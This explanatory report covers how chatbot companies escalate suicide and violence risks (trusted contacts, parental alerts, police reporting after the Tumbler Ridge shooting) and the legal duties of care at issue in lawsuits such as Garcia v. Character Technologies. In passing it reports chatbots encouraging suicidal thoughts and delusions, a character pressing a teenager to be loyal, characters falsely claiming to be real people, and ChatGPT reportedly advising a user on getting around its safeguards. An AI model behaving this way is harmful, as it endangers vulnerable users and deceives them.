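A company can also restrict the chatbot. The mildest restriction is to refuse a dangerous request and keep talking. The companion app CHAI scans every message for self-harm content and, when it finds any, refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply, according to CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services*. ChatGPT may suggest a break after long use. A company could pause the chat or close it. Software can take any of these steps within seconds, but pausing or closing the chat on a false alarm could shut out a user who was never in danger.

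Stopping the chat makes most sense when the chatbot is endangering the user, for example by encouraging suicidal thoughts. But someone who has just disclosed such thoughts may take an abrupt ending as another rejection. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a user in crisis may be harmful, and Common Sense Media considers ending the conversation a poor response. The user could also switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

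Blocking harmful content while letting the person keep talking is usually safer than ending the conversation. Anthropic says Claude is designed to remain supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people. This approach depends on the chatbot's replies staying safe over a long conversation, and they don't always. If the replies begin to deteriorate, the company could keep the conversation open by switching to a safer model or a short, fixed set of replies.

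### OpenAI's trusted contacts

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a ChatGPT feature that can alert a user's friend or relative. Adults can nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is now available in most countries, but only for personal accounts.

The alert process begins when software detects that the user may be discussing suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. ChatGPT then warns the user that it may notify the contact, and encourages the user to write to that person first, with suggested opening lines. Trained reviewers read the conversation. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or WhatsApp, or in the app, asking them to check in with the user because suicide came up in a worrying way. The message includes none of the conversation.

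OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If a woman sends a worrying message at one in the morning and OpenAI meets that target, her brother, who is her trusted contact, gets an alert by about two but may not see it until breakfast. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

The feature may also miss the people who need it most. Someone with no close friends has nobody to nominate, and someone already suicidal may not want to set it up. It covers suicide but not psychosis, so it would probably not have alerted the Danish student's family to his delusions.

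OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the person who gets an alert to ask the user directly about suicide, since asking does not increase suicidal thoughts, and to avoid making the user feel guilty or judged. A contact who cannot reach the user should try another way or ask someone else to check on them. If the user may be in immediate danger, the contact should call emergency services.

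### Alerts to parents

OpenAI launched alerts for parents on 29 September 2025. The alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Trained reviewers check serious self-harm concerns before OpenAI alerts a parent. By late 2026, parents could also receive alerts about possible signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI deactivated the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

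OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might sometimes send parents a false alarm, but thought this better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach a parent. Its current guide, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes no such step and tells parents to call emergency services themselves. The guide also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some dangers.

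Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, describes repeatedly using explicit language on a linked teen account without triggering an alert to the parent. The article appeared on the website of a company that sells a rival monitoring app, and OpenAI's reviewers may have recognised the messages as a test. Even so, parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert as evidence that a child is safe.

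A teenager can unlink their account from a parent's at any time. The parent is notified but gets no further safety alerts. The alerts also stop when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, so a mistaken age estimate could end them early.

### Objections to telling relatives

The most basic objection to human review and alerts is that they intrude on the user's privacy. A user may have told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts because they did not want anyone to know. Human review lets a stranger read those messages, and even a brief alert reveals something the user cannot take back. OpenAI limits the intrusion for adults by letting them choose the contact, warning them before any alert, and leaving the conversation out of it. But a contact who knows only that "suicide came up" may not know whether to phone tomorrow or drive over immediately.

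An alert could also reach the person causing the distress. A gay teenager whose father has threatened to throw him out could be in more danger if his father learns something is wrong. A controlling husband could pressure his wife into naming him as her contact. Adults can change their trusted contact, but teenagers can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Letting a teenager nominate another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would address some of these cases. Reviewers could also hold back an alert if the conversation describes abuse at home, although the user would then need another way to get help.

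Finally, Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people already hide suicidal thoughts to avoid involuntary hospitalisation, and some users may do the same if they expect ChatGPT to contact their family. The company would then detect fewer people in danger, and the chatbot would give those who hid their thoughts less help. Nobody has published data on how often this happens. The risk seems smaller for an alert that an adult chose while well than for one a parent set up.

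For adults, these objections are good reasons to keep the feature optional but not to abandon it. The case for alerting parents without a teenager's agreement is stronger when death may be imminent and weaker when the concern is vague or the home may be unsafe.

### How therapists and crisis lines escalate

Therapists usually start with more information than a chatbot does. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the best predictors of future risk, and most chatbots have no reliable record of either. Therapists can ask about both and use a structured scale such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. If the danger grows, they can see the patient more often, involve the family or arrange hospital care. They may also have to break confidentiality when the danger is imminent.

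A crisis counsellor may know as little about a caller's past as a chatbot does, but can ask questions and judge the answers. Counsellors typically try to agree with the caller on a way to stay safe before sending emergency services. OpenAI's reviewers do not talk to the user, so they have more difficulty telling a passing thought from a plan.

Professionals cannot reliably predict suicide either. Robert Litman, who helped found the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. This is a good reason to prefer steps that do little harm if the danger was overestimated. A call from a friend can help even someone who was never going to attempt suicide, without the risk that an unnecessary police visit will leave them afraid to ask for help again.

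A therapist can follow up the next day. OpenAI leaves follow-up to the user's trusted contact, a friend or relative, and advises that person to arrange another conversation before the current one ends.

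## When a company should warn police or potential victims

If a user talks about hurting someone else, a helpline number may not be enough, and the company has to decide whether to tell the police or the person in danger. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, turned that decision into a legal and political dispute in Canada and the United States.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

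In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager who later carried out a shooting. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). The teenager then used a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public.

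OpenAI has confirmed its own part in these events, but it is less certain what the teenager wrote before the ban. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that her messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting Canadian police. A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that she was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). *Mother Jones* has reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards. Some of these conversations may have been on the second account, so they do not show what the reviewers saw in June 2025.

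In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American law if the events had happened in the United States.

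### OpenAI's revised rules

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, says that OpenAI has made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user when there may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to improve its detection of banned users who come back.

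According to the letter, OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. This is hard to check because the letter includes neither the messages nor the detailed criteria. Danger is also much easier to see in an account after its owner has killed eight people.

Under the revised rules, reviewers still look for imminent violence, but the shooting came almost eight months after the ban. Someone who plans slowly may not be an imminent danger on the day a reviewer reads the account. Imminence is a sensible test for sending armed officers to a house at night, but less so for asking a police threat-assessment team to make inquiries over the next week.

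OpenAI could also recheck accounts it has already banned whenever it loosens its criteria. O'Leary writes that the company began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. If so, rechecking accounts banned for violence might have led OpenAI to report this one in time. These checks would cover far fewer accounts than the company's software already scans every day.

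### The lawsuits

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with a severe brain injury, sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026. In April, lawyers filed suits in a US federal court on behalf of Gebala and the families of the six people killed at the school. The claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Gebala's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting a mass shooting. They want the court to make the company keep banned violent users off ChatGPT and alert the police whenever its systems identify a "real-world risk of violence". OpenAI responded that it has zero tolerance for the use of its tools in violence and has strengthened its safeguards.

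Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Premier Eby blamed these suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable. Later that month, British Columbia itself sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

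OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company argues they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. OpenAI says the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, gun rules and mental health care, which local courts and jurors are best placed to judge. This is a serious argument, but OpenAI itself decided not to call the police, and its headquarters are in California. British Columbia is also now suing in California. Money is probably at stake too, since Canadian law has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978.

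No ruling on these motions had been reported by early December. On 3 December, however, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the shooter's ChatGPT logs should become public on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI and Altman had wanted to keep the logs sealed, but Corley found that they had not given compelling reasons, partly because the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons.

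Corley also wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Her order concerns public access to the logs and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. The Canadian Press reported on 30 October that OpenAI is separately contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents.

### The Tarasoff decision

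The best-known precedent for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer, and Poddar killed her after she returned.

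The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist concludes, or should have concluded by the standards of the profession, that a patient is a serious danger to someone. The rule is usually called the "duty to warn", which is a little misleading because reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. California's legislature later narrowed the rule. A therapist there can now be liable only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police is protected from liability.

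Canadian law is less settled. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court let a psychiatrist reveal a man's plans to kill, even though he had examined the man for the defence lawyer. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, how serious the harm would be, and whether it was imminent. It did not decide whether anyone could sue the psychiatrist for staying silent.

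### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

People generally have no legal duty to stop one stranger from hurting another. The court made an exception in *Tarasoff* because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. A user may well tell a chatbot more than she would tell a therapist, and Gebala's parents allege that the shooter treated ChatGPT as a trusted confidante. But the employees who decided whether to call the police had only reviewed the shooter's account. They were more like the campus police who questioned Poddar, and the court held that those officers owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar.

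Therapists are also professionally trained to assess patients and, unlike OpenAI's reviewers, can question them directly. The reviewers do have a more exact record of what the user said. Now that OpenAI uses mental health experts in difficult cases, a court could more reasonably hold it to a professional standard. It would be unfortunate if that risk discouraged other companies from hiring such experts.

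Tarasoff was one identifiable woman, but in 1980 the same court decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, in which a young offender had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one. The county released him without telling the police or local parents, and he killed a boy. The court found no duty to warn, because the threat was to a large group of people. A vague threat against a school's students might not create a duty to warn for the same reason. However, this argument is weaker against having to tell the police, because they can investigate a threat without knowing who the victim would be, as long as they can find the person who made it.

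A therapist can start the process of hospitalizing a dangerous patient, which no chatbot company can do. OpenAI closed the shooter's account, but she used another. But a company controls its chatbot's replies far more than a therapist controls a patient. If a chatbot helps a user plan an attack, plaintiffs can also sue over what the product did, without relying on *Tarasoff*.

The last difference is the number of people involved. A therapist might have 50 patients, while OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. If the company had to protect everyone its users might hurt, it would have to monitor all their conversations for threats. But a court could limit the duty to accounts that a human reviewer has already examined for violence. The comparison with a therapist is strongest for those accounts, because a person has had to judge how dangerous a particular user was.

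### The San Francisco stalking case

A case in San Francisco resembles *Tarasoff* more closely because the potential victim is one woman, who had asked OpenAI for help. The woman, identified in court papers as Jane Doe, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She says OpenAI's systems banned his account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", but the company soon restored it and apologised to him. She also says OpenAI later called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing.

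Police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but later ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state. OpenAI says it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true. The outcome of the May hearing does not appear to be public.

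OpenAI objected that barring the man from all use of ChatGPT could violate his right to free speech. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, law professor Eugene Volokh agrees that this is a serious concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and the court did not hear from him. Volokh accepts that such an emergency order might be justifiable for someone who is seriously ill and has committed a crime. OpenAI was free to suspend the account without a court order. Three weeks without ChatGPT is a small loss compared with what Doe says she feared, but a longer ban would need a hearing at which someone spoke for the man.

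If Doe's account is right, OpenAI could also have warned her unusually easily, because she had already written to the company. A company generally has no contact details for the people its users threaten, and guessing could frighten or endanger the wrong person. OpenAI could have told Doe that it took the danger seriously and urged her to go to the police, without showing her any of the user's messages.

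### What reporting a user can cost

The case for earlier warnings is that they give other people time to act. If police had learned about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, they could have spoken to the teenager and her family and checked whether there were guns in the house. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the shooting. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but his patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

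False reports are likely because very few people who write about violence go on to kill anyone. Most suicide alerts can also be false, even when the detector is fairly accurate, but the problem is harder with violence. Human review helps, but reviewers make mistakes too. Doe's lawyers cited a ChatGPT conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent plans. Volokh read the exhibits and thinks it was probably about the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus. An employee who saw only the title might have called the police about a delusion that threatened nobody.

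A police visit can be dangerous for someone with psychosis. According to *The Washington Post*, American police shot and killed about a thousand people a year between 2015 and 2024, and roughly a fifth of them had shown signs of mental illness. The risk from any one visit is much smaller than these figures might suggest. But if a man believes people are spying on him through his computer, having officers come to his door because of something he typed could strengthen the delusion and make him less willing to see a doctor. A nurse who visits with an officer may be able to calm him, though many small towns have no such team.

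Reporting also requires surveillance, because a company must examine conversations before it can report them. Sharon Polsky, a privacy advocate quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, questions how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". OpenAI already scans for violent content, so reporting a few more of the accounts it has reviewed would add little surveillance, but a law requiring companies to look for every possible threat would add a great deal.

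Finally, users may stop being candid. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might ask a chatbot how to get help, but not if he expects the police to come. One judge made a similar objection in *Tarasoff*, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts from therapists. Some evidence supports this. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that homicides rose by about 5 percent where the law required therapists to warn. But therapists' patients probably commit only a small share of homicides, so other differences between the states may explain part of the increase.

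These drawbacks are good reasons not to report every violent message, but they are weaker when a trained reviewer has read the conversation in context and believes the user seriously intends to hurt people. The company should then tell the police, even if the user has not chosen a date. It should also describe what the user wrote and any sign of mental illness, so that the police can decide whom to send.

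### Canada's proposed rules

Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons on 10 June, four months after the shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when the operator of a large chatbot or social media service "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is not the clear duty to report that some victims' families had hoped for, because the bill says "should" and does not list following the guidelines among operators' duties. However, later regulations could require specific measures when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and a court might treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful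 company would do.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who is told | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning of violence | Police | Company policy, since revised |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Possible imminent violence, even without a known target, means or time | Police | Company policy |
| Order sought in Gebala's suit | A "real-world risk of violence" | Police | No ruling reported |
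| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | Proposed guidelines |
| California law on therapists | A serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | Victim and police | Legal duty |

The bill's trigger does not mention imminence, so it could cover someone who plans harm over a long period, whom OpenAI's criteria might miss. It could also cover many more harmless people, depending on how the Commission writes the guidelines. The Commission would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

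Companies would also have to report to the Commission what criteria they use for contacting the police, and how often and in what circumstances they do so. The public version of these reports would leave out the circumstances, but it could include the number of referrals unless this might harm an investigation. Even that number would be useful, because outsiders know little about how often chatbot companies report users to the police.

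The bill would not require companies to search conversations for threats. This limits surveillance, but a company could then face fewer difficult decisions by looking less carefully. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will distort companies' incentives, and a company afraid of a large fine might well report too many people.

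In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was not clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

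## Whether chatbot makers owe users a duty of care

Many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies come from users or their families, not from people a user attacked. They usually claim that the company was negligent and its chatbot is a defective product. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to someone. Product liability makes a company responsible for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. One federal judge has let both kinds of claim go forward against a chatbot company, but no court appears to have decided either kind after a trial.

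### What a plaintiff has to show

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder becomes manic while a chatbot praises his plan to save the world, and he is hospitalized. To win a negligence claim against the chatbot's maker, he has to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this caused or worsened his illness, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

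A plaintiff's argument on duty depends on how he describes the harm. People generally have to avoid creating a risk of physical injury to others, but seldom have to rescue a stranger from a danger they didn't create. If the chatbot encouraged his delusions, the company helped create the danger. If it only failed to notice that he was ill, he would probably need to show a special relationship, as in *Tarasoff*. Many transcripts show the chatbot doing both.

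A plaintiff could cite OpenAI's testing as evidence of a lack of care. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had tests for self-harm but none for delusions. A jury might consider that careless for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Causation, which the next section covers, is often harder to prove.

A plaintiff who claims a design defect would not have to prove carelessness, but he would have to show that the chatbot is a product and that its design was defective. California courts use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other weighs the design's risks against its benefits, considering safer designs that were feasible at the time. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

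Companies may reply that no engineer chose the harmful words. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a plaintiff can compare two designs without knowing how either works inside. On psychosis-bench, a scripted test, Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed delusions far less than GPT-4o did, and both models were available in the summer of 2025. The company could object that such a test does not show how another model would have answered a particular user.

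A failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew or should have known about, no adequate warning, and an injury that a warning would have prevented. The last element could be difficult to prove when the user is an adult with psychosis. Knowing how language models work did not protect the American woman who looked for her dead brother, so a warning under the chat box might not have helped her. A warning to a parent or partner who could step in is more promising.

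### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed what her lawyers call the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had begun using Character.AI in 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. She sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, summarizes their allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The family alleges that Sewell used the app compulsively, lost sleep, had problems at school and withdrew from other people. Characters allegedly sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to be loyal to it. When he mentioned suicide, the app allegedly activated no meaningful safeguards, and the character kept returning to the subject. Character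 Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let almost all of it continue. The table draws on *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a claim-by-claim account by the law professor Eric Goldman, who thinks the ruling is badly wrong.

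| Claim | Ruling in May 2025 | What Garcia still had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Could proceed for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it | That the design was defective and caused the death |
| Failure to warn | Could proceed | That she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risk |
| Negligence | Could proceed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk | Carelessness and causation |
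| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sex with minors | Could proceed | That text messages can count as simulated sex |
| Deceptive marketing | Could proceed | That characters presented as real people or therapists misled users |
| Unjust enrichment | Could proceed | That the company took more from Sewell's data than the app was worth to him |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | |

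Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was directed at Sewell rather than his mother, Garcia. The dismissal had little effect on Garcia's case, since she could still seek compensation for the death through her other claims.

Former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google later licensed the company's technology, rehired some of the engineers and supplied cloud computing. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the underlying language model. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product, partly because Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much into a chatbot's words.

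Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable when another company builds an app on its model. That seems exaggerated, because Garcia alleged that Google substantially participated in putting the model into the app. A developer that only sells access to a model is in a different position, unless the model itself is defective.

### Why the ruling is not a finding of liability

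The Dispatch explains that at this stage Conway had to assume everything in Garcia's complaint was true. She had no evidence from the companies about what they did. If Google had shown, for example, that engineers fixed the problem its employees raised in 2021, the claim that it knew of a defect might have failed.

After such a ruling, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The companies can then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Only claims that remain after this stage reach a jury.

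In July 2025 Conway refused to let the companies in Garcia's case appeal immediately, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The terms do not appear to be public. No appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it, although lawyers in later chatbot cases cite it often.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits private lawsuits over speech as well as the government's power to punish it. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues that the same principle protects chatbots. Character Technologies relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech, so it did not have to say who was speaking.

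Garcia replied that the First Amendment does not protect a program's predictions of the next word. She argued that even if it did, it would not cover output this harmful, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage". Her ruling left the question open, so Tech Justice Law overstates it by saying she concluded that the output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

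Goldman's main objection, that words strung together are speech in the ordinary sense, is persuasive. A ruling that they are not speech could let a government censor what chatbots say about politics. He also cites an Illinois case, *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a judge rejected, partly on First Amendment grounds, claims that the gaming platform Roblox had addicted its users.

A court can treat a chatbot's output as speech and still allow a lawsuit. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. A chatbot's replies are more like her messages than like an Ozzy Osbourne record, which is the same for every listener, because the chatbot answers one person, sometimes just after that person has mentioned suicide. The comparison is imperfect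 because she knew what she was doing, and a court would have to decide whether carelessness in designing a chatbot is enough for liability.

### Whether Section 230 applies

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents people from suing an online service over content that someone else provided. If a stranger posts a dangerous message on Facebook, the victim can usually sue the stranger but not Facebook. Social media companies have won many cases this way, and according to National Law Review, AI companies will probably try the same defence.

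Plaintiffs can reply that ChatGPT generates its own answers, and Section 230 does not protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the content. The company could argue that the model only rearranges text from users and its training data, but this is hard to reconcile with an answer that appears nowhere else and addresses the user by name. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes its own text would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

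Character.AI might have a slightly better argument against liability than OpenAI, because its users create many of the characters. A user who wrote a character that urges people to hurt themselves would be partly responsible for the result. But the company's model still writes each message. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies.

### Whether a chatbot is a product, and what the terms of use can limit

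Strict product liability developed for physical goods such as cars and power tools, and courts generally do not treat ideas or information as products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the California cases. Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023, a California state court found Facebook more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim. Later that year, a federal judge in California examined each disputed feature separately.

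Conway took a similar approach to the federal judge's, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

Goldman calls this line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is right about some defects but not others. A jury can decide whether an app should have checked ages, or let users report a character, without reading any messages. Sycophancy is much harder to separate from expression, because it resulted from OpenAI's design choices in training but appears only in what the chatbot writes. The California cases against GPT-4o depend heavily on claims of sycophancy,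 so they will test Conway's distinction more severely than *Garcia* did.

If a court ruled that ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, but they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Companies also rely on their terms of use. OpenAI's terms have capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year. Character.AI reminds users on screen that its characters' statements are made up. Garcia alleged in her complaint that some characters insisted they were real people, which undermines such a notice when users most need it.

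These limits are probably the weakest of the four defences when someone has died or been hospitalised. Minors can usually cancel a contract, and California courts generally do not let a manufacturer use one to escape strict liability for injuring a consumer. But the terms can still move a dispute out of court. A Texas mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into private arbitration because her son accepted its terms at 15, and that it claimed to owe at most $100. The company denied ever asserting that limit in her case. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a cap applies to a chatbot user's injuries.

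### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

The largest group of cases about harm to ChatGPT users is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties in the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Their official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. A Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) is California's procedure for handling similar cases together.

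The plaintiffs who asked for coordination filed seven of the 12 lawsuits. In four of them, relatives sued over the deaths of Joseph Ceccanti, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks sued on their own behalf. Brooks is the Ontario man who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula. The other five lawsuits are *Raine*, brought by the family of the 16-year-old who died in 2025; *First County Bank*, brought for the estate of the woman whose son allegedly killed her; and *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*.

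The petition alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it in ways that foster psychological dependence, including a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, and constant availability. It also claims that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which is a much stronger claim than the clinical evidence supports.

Coordination puts one judge in charge of the steps before trial. OpenAI has to hand over a document about GPT-4o's training once instead of 12 times, and a single ruling can settle for all the cases whether ChatGPT is a product. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and has to prove what happened to one person. Judges in such proceedings often try a few representative cases first, and the verdicts help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

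OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over. The Raines, who had sued in August 2025, perhaps had the most to lose from a delay. Coordination is also risky for OpenAI, because one unfavourable ruling would now affect every case.

California's Judicial Council has since confirmed the arrangement, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. There does not appear to be a public trial date, or a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

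California's rules of evidence could help these plaintiffs. In a negligence case, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the company was careless, because allowing this could discourage improvements. Since a 1974 decision, California has not applied this rule to strict product liability. The plaintiffs might therefore be able to show a jury how much less often newer versions of ChatGPT endorse delusions.

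### Vulnerable users and chatbots as confidants

Some plaintiffs argue that a company owes more to a user it knows to be ill. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Garcia raised a related concern in her written testimony to the Senate in September 2025, objecting to a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). A company that stores such details to make its chatbot more engaging can hardly justify not using them for safety as well.

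It is less clear whether the company "knows" what a user typed, because usually no employee has read it. One comparison is a 2018 case about a student's suicide at MIT, in which a Massachusetts court held that a university must take reasonable steps if it actually knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has said that he plans to. General signs of unhappiness are not enough, and the student's father lost the case.

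An explicit statement to a chatbot resembles the knowledge that court required, but an alert from a classifier is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, only one alert in eight was correct. A reasonable duty would therefore grow with the certainty of the danger. An uncertain alert might require a more careful reply and a helpline number, which would do little harm if the alert is wrong. A human reviewer's judgement that the user is in serious danger might require more.

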